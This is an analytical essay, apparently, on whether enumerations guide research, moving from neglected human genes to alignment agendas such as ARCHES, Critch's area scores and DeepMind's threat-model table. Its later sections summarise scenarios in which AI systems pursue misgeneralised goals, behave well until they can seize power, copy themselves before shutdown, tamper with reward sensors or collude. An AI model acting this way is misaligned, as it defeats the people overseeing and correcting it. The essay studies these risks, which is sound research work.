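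Genes that were studied early continued to receive a disproportionate share of research decades later. The 16 percent of genes that had appeared in a paper by 1991 accounted for 49 percent of the literature in 2015, while 27 percent of genes had never been the main subject of a paper. For most of that 27 percent, public databases already held data that researchers could have used to start an experiment. Stoeger and colleagues estimated that studying every gene adequately would take at least five more decades at the existing pace.

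### Lost between the experiment and the abstract

Many biologists now run experiments that test all genes at once, which is a literal form of enumeration. In *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024) compared the hits from such experiments with the genes that the researchers named in their papers' titles or abstracts.

| What the experiment measured | Papers | Hit genes | Named in a title or abstract |
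|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of disabling each gene | 15 | 9,268 | 18 (0.2%) |
| Changes in gene activity | 148 | 18,295 | 161 (0.9%) |
| Which proteins bind to each other | 296 | 7,919 | 311 (3.9%) |
| Inherited variants linked to a trait | 450 | 1,043 | 413 (39.6%) |

The low percentages are weaker evidence of neglect than they seem. An abstract has room for only a few genes, and being a hit in at least one of 148 experiments means little when the 18,295 hits make up about nine in ten of all human protein-coding genes. The stronger evidence is that the genes researchers chose to name were much better studied than the hits as a whole. Later papers that cited these experiments also mostly kept to well-known genes.

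Even a short list of promising genes may not get much attention. An NIH partnership had picked out likely targets for treating Alzheimer's disease, and 44 percent of them had never appeared in the title or abstract of any paper on Alzheimer's. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* describes similar neglect in research on a new disease, where researchers passed over genes flagged in genome-wide data unless those genes were already popular for other reasons.

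Richardson and colleagues then tested 45 proposed explanations and found that 33 were associated with whether a gene was named. The best yes-or-no predictor was whether a large repository stocked a plasmid (a ring of DNA that biologists use as a tool) for the gene. This may be further evidence that tools matter, though Richardson and colleagues suspect that the causation partly runs the other way, because laboratories make plasmids for the genes they already study.

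Their remedy is a program called FMUG (short for "find my understudied genes"), which lets a laboratory filter its hits by what it is equipped to do. An early version drew their attention to *Sfpq*, a gene that cells need to copy long genes and that nobody had studied in ageing. It becomes less active in old mice, which suggested that long genes in general lose activity with age, and data from several species supported this. They published in December 2022. Another group published a similar finding in January 2023 and a third in March, so the program probably brought this discovery forward by a few weeks at most.

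### Silencing unknown genes in flies

The most direct way to find out whether neglected genes deserve more attention is to take a batch of them and see what they do. Rocha, Jayaram and colleagues (2023) did this with fruit flies in *Functional unknomics*. They started with a database, the Unknome, which gives each protein a "knownness" score by adding up weights for the statements about its function in a standard public catalogue. The weight depends on the evidence for the statement: 0.9 if it is traceable to a published author, 0.8 for a direct experiment, 0.5 for a resemblance to a known protein, and 0 for an unchecked automatic entry. A family of related proteins in different species takes the score of its highest-scoring member.

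For the experiment, they selected families that scored 1.0 or less, so a family with a single experimental result (0.8) still counted as unknown. They also required the gene to occur in both humans and flies and in at least 80 percent of the available animal genomes. This gave 629 fly genes. An existing library of flies, bred so that researchers could silence one gene at a time, covered 358 of these genes, so they excluded the other 271.

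At first, silencing seemed to kill or cripple the flies for 162 of the 358 genes. Other researchers then reported that in some of the library's flies, the added DNA sat at a place in the genome where it did harm by itself. Rocha and colleagues excluded those flies, which left 260 genes. Of these, 62 (24 percent) appeared to be essential for life. They tested the other 198 for effects on fertility, wing growth, climbing, the clearing of damaged proteins, and survival under starvation or chemical stress, and found some effect for 59.

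Of the 260 genes, 121 (47 percent) had a detectable effect. That would be a very high yield for a search through drug-like molecules, but some of the effects are probably false alarms. Rocha and colleagues retested seven of the 59 hits by disrupting the genes themselves, and confirmed four. At that rate about 34 of the 59 would be real, though a sample of seven is far too small to settle it. They also did not run the same tests on a random set of well-known genes, so we can't tell whether the unknown genes were more or less likely than average to have a detectable effect.

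One confirmed gene affects Notch signalling, which helps determine what cells become in the embryo. Another group reached a similar conclusion about this gene. Five of the genes linked to male sterility in flies match human genes for a disease in which cilia, the tiny beating hairs on some cells, do not move properly. Other scientists were finding those human genes at the same time by sequencing patients.

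The share of human protein families with a score of 2 or less fell from 43 to 23 percent in ten years. Rocha and colleagues call this slow, though the share nearly halved. But a family needs only three experimental results to score above 2, and some entries in the catalogue are wrong. For example, the catalogue listed one protein as an enzyme that cuts other proteins, although it lacks the parts needed to cut them.

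### A hundred million dollars for dark proteins

The NIH tried a larger remedy with its programme Illuminating the Druggable Genome, which covered three families that contain many drug targets: kinases, ion channels (which let charged atoms through cell membranes) and a large group of receptors called GPCRs. The programme spent $25.5 million on a pilot phase from 2014 and had a further $71 million for the main phase, which ended in 2023 (Sharma, 2024, *Illuminating the Druggable Genome Program*). A protein counted as understudied if it had few or no publications and no standard NIH research grant.

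The money paid for three kinds of help. The first was Pharos, a public database that sorts human proteins into four levels, from those that an approved drug already targets down to "dark" ones about which scientists know almost nothing. The list used in *FAVA*, taken from the programme in 2022, had about 6,000 dark proteins. The second was specialist centres that made reagents and measured what the proteins do. The third was small grants for projects that might otherwise go unfunded for lack of preliminary data, according to BioCentury's *Funding forgotten proteins* (2014), published at the launch.

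By January 2024, 98 of these small grants had led to work on more than 120 dark proteins and over 60 papers. The most advanced work is on a kinase called RIOK3. A grant holder found that it plays a part in inflammation and the response to viruses, then joined the company Dermaxon to develop it as a target for a form of lupus that affects the skin. The team has molecules that bind RIOK3 tightly, but no drug yet. Sharma credits the main phase with a better understanding of nearly 100 proteins. The whole programme therefore cost about $1 million per protein, although other researchers also use the database and reagents.

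These are the programme's own figures, and they mostly measure output. Sharma reports growing interest in the three families, but showing that the programme caused it would require a comparison with similar proteins outside the programme. According to a grant abstract reproduced in AI Analytics' *Illuminating the Druggable Genome Data Coordinating Center*, nobody was evaluating the results of the small grants or storing them in one place, and they might be lost.

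NCATS, the NIH centre that helped to run the programme, published a retrospective in July 2025, which is listed on its page *Illuminating the Druggable Genome (IDG)*. The small grants have continued since the programme ended, in a narrower form. NIH's *Pilot Projects Investigating Understudied Proteins Associated with Rare Diseases* (2025) invites applications for proteins that are both neglected and linked to a rare disease. OpenGrants lists the awards at $100,000 each, with a deadline in November 2027. Requiring a link to a rare disease is sensible, given what happened with BRAF, because it adds a reason to care about the particular protein.

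### Tools, careers and money

There is a strong case that a list does little without tools for working on its entries. Rocha and colleagues set out to study neglected genes but lost 43 percent of their candidates because the fly library did not include them. Making the missing tools is also hard. *A Target Class Ligandability Evaluation of WD40 Repeat-Containing Proteins* reports that researchers purified 95 members of one large protein family and found molecules that bind to seven of them.

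The evidence on careers is mixed. Rocha and colleagues cite findings that junior scientists who work on little-studied genes are less likely to eventually run a laboratory. But Richardson and colleagues found that since 2001, papers on less popular genes have tended to collect more citations than papers on popular ones. Both can be true because citation counts leave out projects that produced nothing to publish, a risk that falls on the doctoral student who picks an obscure gene.

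Funding rules matter, but loosening them may not be enough to get unfamiliar genes studied. Stoeger and colleagues examined papers from NIH grants for exploratory research, which do not require preliminary data. Applicants still mostly proposed familiar genes, and the papers were as lopsided as the rest, with 5 percent of genes accounting for half of them. A list can direct research quite effectively when a funder ties money to it. The small grants for dark proteins avoided the problem because they paid only for work on eligible proteins.

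### Good reasons to leave a gene alone

Researchers may be right to neglect some genes. In *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) compared the 500 most studied human genes with 500 drawn at random from the less studied half. One measure was each gene's rate of mutations that alter the protein, divided by its rate of mutations that do not, since the ancestors of humans and macaques separated. If altering the protein did no harm, this ratio would be close to 1. Natural selection removes harmful changes, so an important protein has a low ratio.

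The median ratio was 0.077 for the most studied genes and 0.131 for the less studied ones. The most studied genes are thus under tighter constraint, which suggests that scientists have not chosen them at random. But both medians are far below 1, so the typical less studied gene also makes a protein that natural selection has conserved.

The difference in activity was larger. The median activity of the less studied genes, averaged across tissues, was about a quarter of that of the popular ones, and they were more likely to be active in only a few tissues. A biologist may therefore find no trace of their proteins in the usual laboratory cells. This is a poor reason to think that a gene is unimportant. It does suggest that studying the gene will be difficult, though better methods may remove that difficulty.

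Eswaran and colleagues probably understate the difference, because they left out genes with fewer than ten papers, and their evolutionary comparison included only genes with a clear counterpart in the macaque. These criteria would exclude many of the most obscure genes.

This also limits what the fly experiment can show. Rocha and colleagues chose neglected genes that nearly all animals share, and these are the ones most likely to matter. Their results are good evidence that researchers have overlooked some important genes, and that conservation across species is a useful screen for them. A gene that arose recently and is active in only one tissue could easily be less worth studying.

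### Answers to the four questions

| Case | Did the enumeration name it first? | Did work follow? | Did others use the result? | Did the enumeration cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRAF, PINK1 and LRRK2 | Only among hundreds of kinases | Yes | Yes, including an approved drug for BRAF | In part, but links to disease singled them out |
| Eight nuclear receptors | Yes, as members of the family | Yes | Yes | In part, and the probes seem to have mattered more |
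| *Sfpq* and long genes in ageing | Yes, for the group that used FMUG | Yes | Too early to say | For that group, but two others got there separately |
| Unknown fly genes | Yes | Yes, on 260 of 629 | Other researchers have reused the gene set | Yes for the tests, though others found some functions independently |
| RIOK3 | Yes, as an understudied kinase | Yes | One company is developing it | Probably, together with a grant reserved for such proteins |

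## A grid of people delegating to AI systems (ARCHES, 2020)

Anyone listing possible alignment research must first decide which dimensions to use. Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, chose two for *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). One is the number of people and AI systems in a situation, and the other is what the people need to be able to do. They used the resulting grid of 12 cells to organise 29 research directions.

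ARCHES uses "existential safety" to mean keeping AI from causing human extinction. Its main concern is "prepotent" AI, which once released would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and which nobody could stop. Such AI need not be smarter than people at everything. A virus, for example, can kill a far more intelligent animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. Many AI systems acting together could also cause a catastrophe for which no single system is responsible.

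### The twelve cells

Critch and Krueger describe the use of AI as delegation, in which one or more people hand a task to one or more AI systems. Their labels for each case give the number of people first, then the number of AI systems.

- Single/single: one person delegates to one system.
- Single/multi: one person delegates to several systems, such as a fleet of delivery robots.
- Multi/single: several people share one system, as a committee might.
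- Multi/multi: several people delegate to several systems, as when rival companies each use their own.

An institution counts as one person if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one. Programs count as separate systems if each exchanges much more information internally than with the others.

The second dimension has three values. Comprehension is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to tell it what to do. Control is the ability to keep or regain command when the other two fail, for example by shutting the system down. A manager likewise needs to have some idea of what an employee can do, explain the job, and be able to revoke the employee's building access.

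The table shows how many of the 29 directions fall in each cell.

| | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Single/multi | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Multi/single | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Multi/multi | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 7 | 29 |

The single/single row includes transparency, which lets people see how a system reaches its decisions, and corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it or turn it off. One single/multi direction is to make the messages AI systems send each other readable to people. The only entry for multi/single control is sharing the power to run a system, for instance by requiring a password from each member of a committee. Multi/multi comprehension also has one entry, working out what resources a group would need to build a prepotent system, so that outsiders know whom to inspect.

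The totals fall from 12 to 4 down the table, but they do not measure neglect. Critch and Krueger chose the directions partly for variety, and they listed each one only in the first cell where it was relevant. Transparency therefore counts only under single/single, though a committee would need it too. Several directions build on earlier work, including Critch's own research on plans that people with different beliefs can all accept, and on cooperation between programs that can read each other's code. Critch and Krueger seem to have used the grid mainly to organize ideas they already had.

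Two entries in the multi/single row are in tension. One would let a committee discuss an AI system without the system finding out what the members said, while the other would have the system model the committee's discussions to serve it better. Critch and Krueger keep both and suggest that reconciling them may be an important problem in itself.

### The empty cell

ARCHES lists no research directions for single/multi control. Critch and Krueger note that some single/single control work, such as corrigibility, is also relevant here, but they also describe problems that arise only with several AI systems.

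A system might send a copy of its code to another system before anyone turns it off. A shutdown procedure may also be safe for each system separately but unsafe for all of them together, just as a hospital can spare one sick doctor but not every doctor on the same day. It can also be unsafe for a few systems to keep running when most have stopped. For example, it is normally safe for a pilot to take off, but not if the air traffic controllers have all gone on strike.

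Critch and Krueger looked for existing work and found mostly patents for shutting down parts of computer networks. The patents give little detail and rely on components that follow fixed rules, whereas AI systems learn their behaviour. Critch and Krueger therefore identified only problems in this cell and left readers to find a research direction.

This empty cell is the clearest example of something the grid shows that an ordinary list would not. Someone listing promising projects would have had no reason to mention a cell without one. The cell is empty partly because of the filing rule, but the hospital problem would belong there under any rule. That problem has become more practical now that companies sell AI agents that work in teams, but no research programme is known to have started from this cell.

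### Beyond one person and one system

When Critch and Krueger wrote, most technical research cited as relevant to catastrophic risk concerned single/single delegation. To support this, they compare their report with five research agendas published between 2014 and 2018, and judge that four of them do not directly address systems that serve several people. The exception, a 2015 list of priorities by Stuart Russell and colleagues, touches on the subject in its section on law and ethics.

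Five agendas are a small sample, and the comparison is about the number of people, not the number of systems. Computer scientists had been studying groups of cooperating programs since at least the 1990s, and Critch and Krueger themselves call learning in hierarchies "neither new nor neglected". The gap they saw was in safety research. (A later table by DeepMind of the ways AI could cause catastrophe also has empty cells where several systems interact.)

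ARCHES looks beyond the case of one person and one AI system mainly because of what it calls the multiplicity thesis. It argues that soon after one person can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, there will probably be incentives for more people to share control of it and for more such systems to exist. Outsiders will want a say in anything so powerful, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rivals who see what the system can do will try to build their own.

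Events since 2020 have supported the thesis. Several companies now sell AI models of similar ability, and many millions of people use them. But this does not show that anyone needed to do technical research on multi/multi delegation in advance. Critch and Krueger themselves raise the optimistic possibility that people might manage the new systems by ordinary political means. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. Engineers also govern the internet's basic protocols without a formal hierarchy.

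Critch and Krueger contrast this with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing trading programs contributed to a sudden fall in the US stock market, and with the First World War, when tactics lagged behind weapons with terrible results. They also ask readers to imagine that in ten years half of all people will be able to think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might flourish, but pollution or new ways of seizing power might also spread before anyone could respond.

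ARCHES does not settle which view is right. It concludes, as an explicit value judgement, that it is wise to think about multi/multi problems in technical detail before the world needs the answers. It adds that research and the products based on it can have opposite effects. A breakthrough in single/single delegation helps researchers who study more complicated cases, but if companies release products based on it, many people and many systems will start to interact at once, whether or not anyone understands what will happen. Society usually learns from products released too early, but it could not learn from one that caused human extinction.

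The weakness of this argument is that it justifies some work in almost any cell where a catastrophe is possible. A researcher cannot use it to decide how to divide time between corrigibility and committees, and Critch and Krueger state in their preface that they do not argue for any order of priority among the 29 directions. Early readers may have found the grid more useful than its contents. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who ran a newsletter about the field, summarised the report without covering the directions. According to a note on LessWrong's page for *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, including them would have made the summary too long, and the introduction and categories seemed more important on average.

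### Critch's scores for ten research areas

Five months later, one of the two researchers did compare research areas. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) gave ten areas scores out of ten for how much they help with existential safety and how neglected they were in 2015 and 2020, with a forecast for 2030. Critch formed these views mostly while writing ARCHES and called the scores "entirely subjective".

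| Research area | People/systems | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | Zero/single | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of what agents are and how they decide) | Zero/single | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training several systems together by trial and error) | Zero/multi | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
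| Preference learning (inferring what people want) | Single/single | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoiding side effects | Single/single | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability (making a system's reasoning understandable) | Single/single | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
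| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

In November, Critch kept the number of people and the number of AI systems from the earlier grid, dropped the three abilities, and added zero as a possible number of people, for research that involves none. That value was missing from the June list, which had looked complete. None of the ten areas is classed as single/multi (one person, several AI systems), although eight of the 29 earlier directions were.

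Critch included only areas in which groups of researchers were already working, so the table can help identify existing work that deserves more people, but not areas where no one is working.

The three areas that involve several people average 7 for helpfulness, and the other seven average 3.6. This follows from Critch's view of how technical research prevents catastrophe. He expects governments and the public to demand, for example, that AI be fair or that it not endanger humanity. Companies can dismiss such a demand as impossible if the necessary methods are ten years away, but less easily if researchers have already published a partial solution. Interpretability mostly concerns a single system, but it also scores well because outsiders cannot hold a company to account for a system that nobody understands.

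Preference learning scores 1 because companies will pay for it anyway, to sell products and advertisements. Critch extended this reasoning to alignment research in general, which he argued brings powerful systems to market sooner and leaves less time for treaties.

Agent foundations gets only 3 for helpfulness, because others could misuse it, but it has the highest score in a separate column for what researchers learn by studying it. Critch illustrates its importance with a case in which AI systems perform some basic operation a million times. To be just 55 percent sure that none of these operations causes a disaster, people need to be about 99.99994 percent sure of each one, because 0.9999994 to the millionth power is roughly 0.55. So a method that seems safe enough for one system may be far from safe for a society full of them.

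### Objections from other researchers

Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop preference learning for AI systems, questioned the low scores in a comment under Critch's post. Critch had assumed that a company releases a product as soon as it is reliable enough, so better methods only lead to an earlier release. Christiano thought companies weigh several qualities together. For example, if a company releases a product once its ratings for reliability and speed add up to 10, research that raises reliability from 5 to 7 lets the company release it at a speed of 3 instead of 5. The product comes out sooner, but it is also more reliable. Critch replied that in practice reliability matters so much that it is roughly the only factor.

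Christiano also defended alignment research on the simpler grounds that AI systems may end up trying to do things nobody wants, and that developers will reduce this danger if they can better control what their systems try to do. For problems among many people and systems, he thought the obvious remedies were to improve institutions directly and to make AI better at tasks that help guide society. He thought neither looked much like computational social choice, and that computer scientists might not be the best people for the work.

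Critch replied that giving every user a more capable and obedient system does not make society as a whole safer and may hasten its destruction. He argued that AI systems should instead be built to fit into society, which requires them to be transparent and visibly fair. He attributed the largest share of extinction risk to causes other than a single system that disobeys its users or creators.

Another commenter, Sammy Martin, argued directly from neglect that even if solving single/single alignment would prevent these problems, we shouldn't rely entirely on that plan A when plan B has had so little attention. Christiano answered that the post made a stronger claim, that plan B matters much more even before considering neglect. Martin's version is easier to defend because it requires only that an additional researcher be worth more in the less-studied area. Critch's version also requires a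 judgement about which dangers are largest, which can't be read off a grid.

Shah objected that preference learning is one of the best ways to meet the demands Critch wanted to anticipate. Most of these demands will arrive as vague phrases, such as "be fair", and someone has to turn each one into a training signal for an AI system. Researchers then have to make sure that the system still behaves fairly in unfamiliar conditions, which is the other area that scored 1. Critch's replies do not address this objection, which is serious because it suggests that the areas at the top of the table depend on those at the bottom. A commenter called Nisan similarly argued that an AI system that helps two people draw up a contract, within limits set by a third, must first be able to do what one person wants.

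Koen Holtman objected to the high scores instead. Holtman had worked for a medical equipment company, where regulators demanded documentation of every step in development and could keep a product off the market. Holtman argued that regulators could require the same of AI companies without any advance in interpretability or accountability research. Daniel Filan added that many demands for accountability are unjust or useless, since established companies often bend regulation to their own advantage. Critch defended Europe's data protection law despite its faults, because it had started the process by which governments decide what technology companies may do.

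Much of the disagreement depends on whether one AI system will suddenly overtake all others or many will improve together, as they have so far. A sudden lead would make that system's relationship with its creators matter most, and Ofer, another commenter, suggested that Critch would then be more optimistic about single/single research. The case for the other rows is stronger if many systems improve together.

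### Three forecasts, seen from 2026

The scores have no unit, so nobody can mark the forecasts strictly right or wrong, but some comparisons are possible with four years to go.

As Critch expected, companies adopted preference learning. They trained their chatbots on human feedback, most famously OpenAI with ChatGPT in 2022, and the method is now routine for commercial models. This fits Critch's claim that alignment research speeds up products. It also fits Christiano's reply, because the training made the models better at following instructions. Nobody can observe what companies would have released without this training.

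Interpretability's score was forecast to fall from 6 to 2 as companies found they needed it to develop their products. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have teams working on it, and start-ups sell it as a service, so the direction of the forecast was correct. Whether 2 will be the right score depends on how much interpretability the world needs, which is harder to judge than the number of researchers.

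Agent foundations had the smallest predicted fall in proportion to its 2020 score, from 8 to 7. Critch estimated that about half of the world's progress in the field came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation in Berkeley. In 2024 the institute turned to policy and public communication and stopped supporting its agent foundations team. Others have continued the work, but a field that depends so heavily on one employer can quickly become more neglected. A smooth line from 2015 to 2030 does not account for this.

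### The growth of multi-agent safety research

The emptier rows of the grid did attract researchers. In December 2020 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford, published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* with colleagues, several of them at DeepMind. The paper covers how AI systems can help people and machines cooperate, and divides the subject into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. The Cooperative AI Foundation launched in 2021 with $15 million to fund such work.

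In 2025, Lewis Hammond of the foundation and many colleagues published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They distinguish three ways groups of AI systems can fail. Systems with the same goal may miscoordinate, systems with different goals may conflict, and systems may collude when people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high. They also describe seven factors that make such failures more likely, including the difficulty of making believable promises.

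The one direct link between this work and the grid is that Critch and Krueger thank Dafoe for editorial feedback, so he knew the report before the cooperative AI agenda came out. A citation would add little, because it would show that someone had read the grid but not that it had changed their plans.

Other evidence suggests the work would have happened anyway. Jesse Clifton's agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* appeared in December 2019, half a year before ARCHES. Joel Leibo of DeepMind, one of Dafoe's co-authors, had published experiments in 2017 on learning systems that choose between cooperation and selfishness, and Critch and Krueger cite them as existing work. The later groups also did not set out to fill the 12 cells. They used different dimensions, with Dafoe and colleagues sorting problems by the abilities that cooperation requires and Hammond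 and colleagues sorting them by type of failure.

The multiplicity thesis may have persuaded some people to enter the field, but it is an argument about incentives. Like Zwicky's argument for dwarf galaxies, it does not depend on a grid.

### Answers to the four questions

| Case | Did the enumeration name it first? | Did work follow? | Did others use the result? | Did the enumeration cause it? |
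|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative and multi-agent safety research | No, Clifton's agenda and DeepMind's experiments came earlier | Yes | Yes, a foundation and many researchers built on it | No clear sign, though Dafoe had read the report |
| Safe shutdown of several systems at once | Yes, as an empty cell with problems but no directions | No known programme | No known use | Nothing to explain |
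| The ten areas that Critch scored | No, all of them already had researchers | Yes | Yes, especially preference learning | No sign of it |

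## Grids of how AI could cause catastrophe

Critch and Krueger sorted research by the number of people and AI systems involved. Other researchers have sorted possible catastrophes, partly in the hope that finding undescribed dangers will reveal neglected safety work. The clearest attempt is a six-cell table that eight members of DeepMind's safety team published in a post on 1 November 2022. The post is one of several collected in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022). Two cells held only question marks, and the team wrote that it would be interesting to see someone fill them.

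The table covers threat models, which are accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to an existential catastrophe such as human extinction. The team compared these accounts to come up with better research projects and choose among them.

### Two causes and two paths

The columns give the technical cause of the misalignment. Specification gaming means that the AI system received bad feedback in training, for example because people rewarded answers that only sounded right. The team counts feedback as good if it rewards exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. Goal misgeneralization means that the system remains competent in situations unlike those in training but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a delivery robot trained only in towns with the depot to the north might learn to head north, and would do so just as efficiently in a town with the depot to the south.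 A middle column holds accounts that involve both.

The rows are two paths to catastrophe. In the first, misaligned power-seeking, an AI system gathers power because power helps with almost any goal. In the second, the interaction of multiple systems, harm comes from complicated interactions between systems that people depend on heavily and can't easily stop or replace. An account doesn't belong in the second row just because it involves several AI systems, since the team expects several in any realistic future.

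The team's companion post, *Threat Model Literature Review*, summarises ten accounts. Michael Cohen and colleagues, Joseph Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra, Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah, Nate Soares, Evan Hubinger and Critch wrote one each, and Paul Christiano wrote two.

| | Specification gaming | Both causes | Goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned power-seeking | Cohen and colleagues | Carlsmith, Christiano's second story, Cotra, Ngo, Shah | Soares, Hubinger |
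| Interaction of multiple systems | Critch, Christiano's first story | ? | ? |

Cotra's account is typical of the grid cell with the most threat models. In it, a company trains a system on human feedback, and the system comes to understand how its trainers judge it. It behaves well while people can correct it, then seizes power once they can't. When the team members looked for a threat model they all found plausible, they settled on one close to Cotra's.

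In Critch's story, companies automate one kind of job after another, and competition drives those that refuse out of business. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, until even their boards can't tell whether they still serve people. They gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live. The outcome doesn't depend on which company or job is automated first, so Critch looks for remedies in the competitive process rather than in any single system.

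Christiano's first story begins with AI that is very good at pursuing whatever is easy to measure. For a while people correct the measures that lead to bad results, but eventually they can't keep up, and human values no longer determine where society is going.

### Why two cells were blank

With only two accounts in a row of three cells, at least one cell had to be blank. The team had reviewed the most popular writings in which the main source of risk was technical, and acknowledged that it had done little analysis of multiple systems. The question marks therefore mean that none of the ten well-known accounts covered those two combinations, which is weak evidence that anyone had overlooked something important.

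Even the occupied cell depends on how the team read Christiano's story. His original text is ambiguous about whether the AI systems seek power, and his later comments suggest he thought they did. The team analysed a version without power-seeking because that version differed most from the other accounts. If they had followed his comments, only Critch's work would have been in the bottom row.

The cell for goal misgeneralization alone has a further problem. The team conceded that, under its definition, a single piece of bad feedback among a huge number would make a failure count as specification gaming. Hardly any real training run could avoid bad feedback entirely, so strictly speaking, almost nothing that happens in practice could fall in the right-hand column. The team still placed Soares and Hubinger there because their main arguments concern generalization.

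It is easy to fill the cell with an invented story. Suppose companies train AI purchasing agents while most sellers are people, and the agents learn to aim for quick agreement, which at that time always comes with a good deal. Later, most sellers are AI systems too, and quick agreements start to divert land and water away from people, but by then the whole economy depends on the agents. This story matches the cell's cause and path. Filling a cell in a table of drugs or engines takes far more work, because someone has to make the drug or engine.

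### What came after the table

Later additions mostly fell outside the cells marked with question marks. When a co-author later reviewed the table, the main new threat model they thought of was Soares's "Deep Deceptiveness", which argues that it is hard to separate an AI system's honesty from its general abilities. The reviewer put it in the power-seeking row, probably under specification gaming but possibly under goal misgeneralization.

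*AI Neorealism*, a post from six weeks after the table, lists both DeepMind posts as related work. It describes an "economic squeeze" in which AI acquires nearly all means of production through individually innocent transactions, and people lose most of their influence over the future. The post says this would most likely be an interaction of multiple systems but gives no technical cause, so the scenario could go in any cell of the bottom row. The post also mentions groups of systems that seek power together, which would belong in both rows.

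The best-known candidate for the bottom row is *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people to take part. As AI replaces human workers, soldiers and artists, that dependence weakens, and losing influence in one area makes it harder for people to resist losing it in the others. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) described a related process, in which many smaller disruptions wear down society until a modest shock causes a collapse.

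"Gradual Disempowerment" fits the row but neither of the cells marked with a question mark. The outcome it describes could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, so it requires neither specification gaming nor goal misgeneralization. The table has no column for that case, although the team noted that interacting systems could fail for other technical reasons. Someone could argue that companies and governments are themselves pursuing badly chosen measures, but that would put the paper in the cell already filled by Critch and Christiano.

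There is no sign that the table prompted the paper. Krueger co-wrote the paper, and its argument continues a line of thought that Christiano and Critch had begun before 2022. It also appeared while research on multi-agent safety was growing for other reasons.

*TASRA* (2023), by Critch and Stuart Russell, takes a different approach to completeness, using a decision tree to divide the harms that AI could do to society into six types. The first type covers harms for which no single institution is mainly responsible, much like those in the bottom row of the DeepMind table. The other five depend on what the technology's creators intended. A grid would have crossed "no responsible creator" with every possible intention of the creator, producing meaningless cells. The tree avoids this because it divides harms by intention only where there is a responsible creator. But because every harm has a place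 in the tree, it is less useful for finding blanks.

### Are the causes too coarse?

An intern at the French organisation EffiSciences compiled a more detailed cheat sheet of the same accounts and objected that the causes listed in the table were inadequate. One example was Cohen's account, in which designers reward an agent for keeping a room at a certain temperature. The agent can't observe the reward directly, only the reading on a sensor. It works out that the reading is what counts and tampers with the sensor. DeepMind's team called this specification gaming, but the intern thought it was more like goal misgeneralization.

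Both interpretations are reasonable. The designers rewarded the wrong thing, but doing so also rewarded the right behaviour as long as the sensor was accurate. The trouble began only when the agent found another way to change the sensor's reading. Cohen's account is the only one in its cell, so moving it would create a third empty cell even though the risk itself would be the same.

The compiler also added social causes. In most of the accounts, society fails to put safeguards in place, and the most commonly cited factor is competitive pressure. This is useful because a government can act on competition even if it can't fix a training process. But a finer grid automatically has more empty cells. If the DeepMind table had a third parameter with three values, it would have 18 cells, and ten accounts that each filled one cell would leave at least eight empty.

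### Fifteen million futures

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, went much further in that direction. They applied general morphological analysis, the modern form of Zwicky's method, to the future of AI as a whole. Their 14 parameters fall into three groups:

- Six describe the technology: how capable it is, how widely it spreads, how fast it improves, what kind of AI it is, what speeds it up, and when it arrives.
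- Three describe its setting: the race between developers, the dominant type of risk, and the main technical danger.
- Five describe control: who develops the AI, in which region, with which safety techniques, and under what international and corporate rules.

The text mentions 47 values, but the results table lists 46, which gives the stated total of configurations. Four parameters with four values each and ten with three make 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544.

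Kilian and colleagues ran a survey instead of a cross-consistency assessment, although the assessment would have been manageable, since 46 values form only 981 pairs across different parameters. They approached university groups, AI companies, risk analysts and readers of alignment forums, and received 42 responses about the impact of each value and 79 about its likelihood. The questions on impact required more speculation, which may explain why they received fewer responses.

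| Value | Impact (out of 100) | Likelihood (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Very fast improvement | 88 | 45 |
| Arms race | 86 | 67 |
| AI that seeks influence | 84 | 65 |
| Advanced AI in under 20 years | 78 | 42 |
| Control of AI in a few hands | 75 | 38 |
| Control spread among several powers | 56 | 66 |
| Many simple AI systems working together | 32 | 66 |

Respondents thought a world of many systems was more likely than one dominated by a single powerful system, which lends some support to work on interactions between systems. The ratings are not probabilities, however, because those for the three non-overlapping periods in which advanced AI could arrive, from under 20 years to more than 40, add up to 151 rather than 100.

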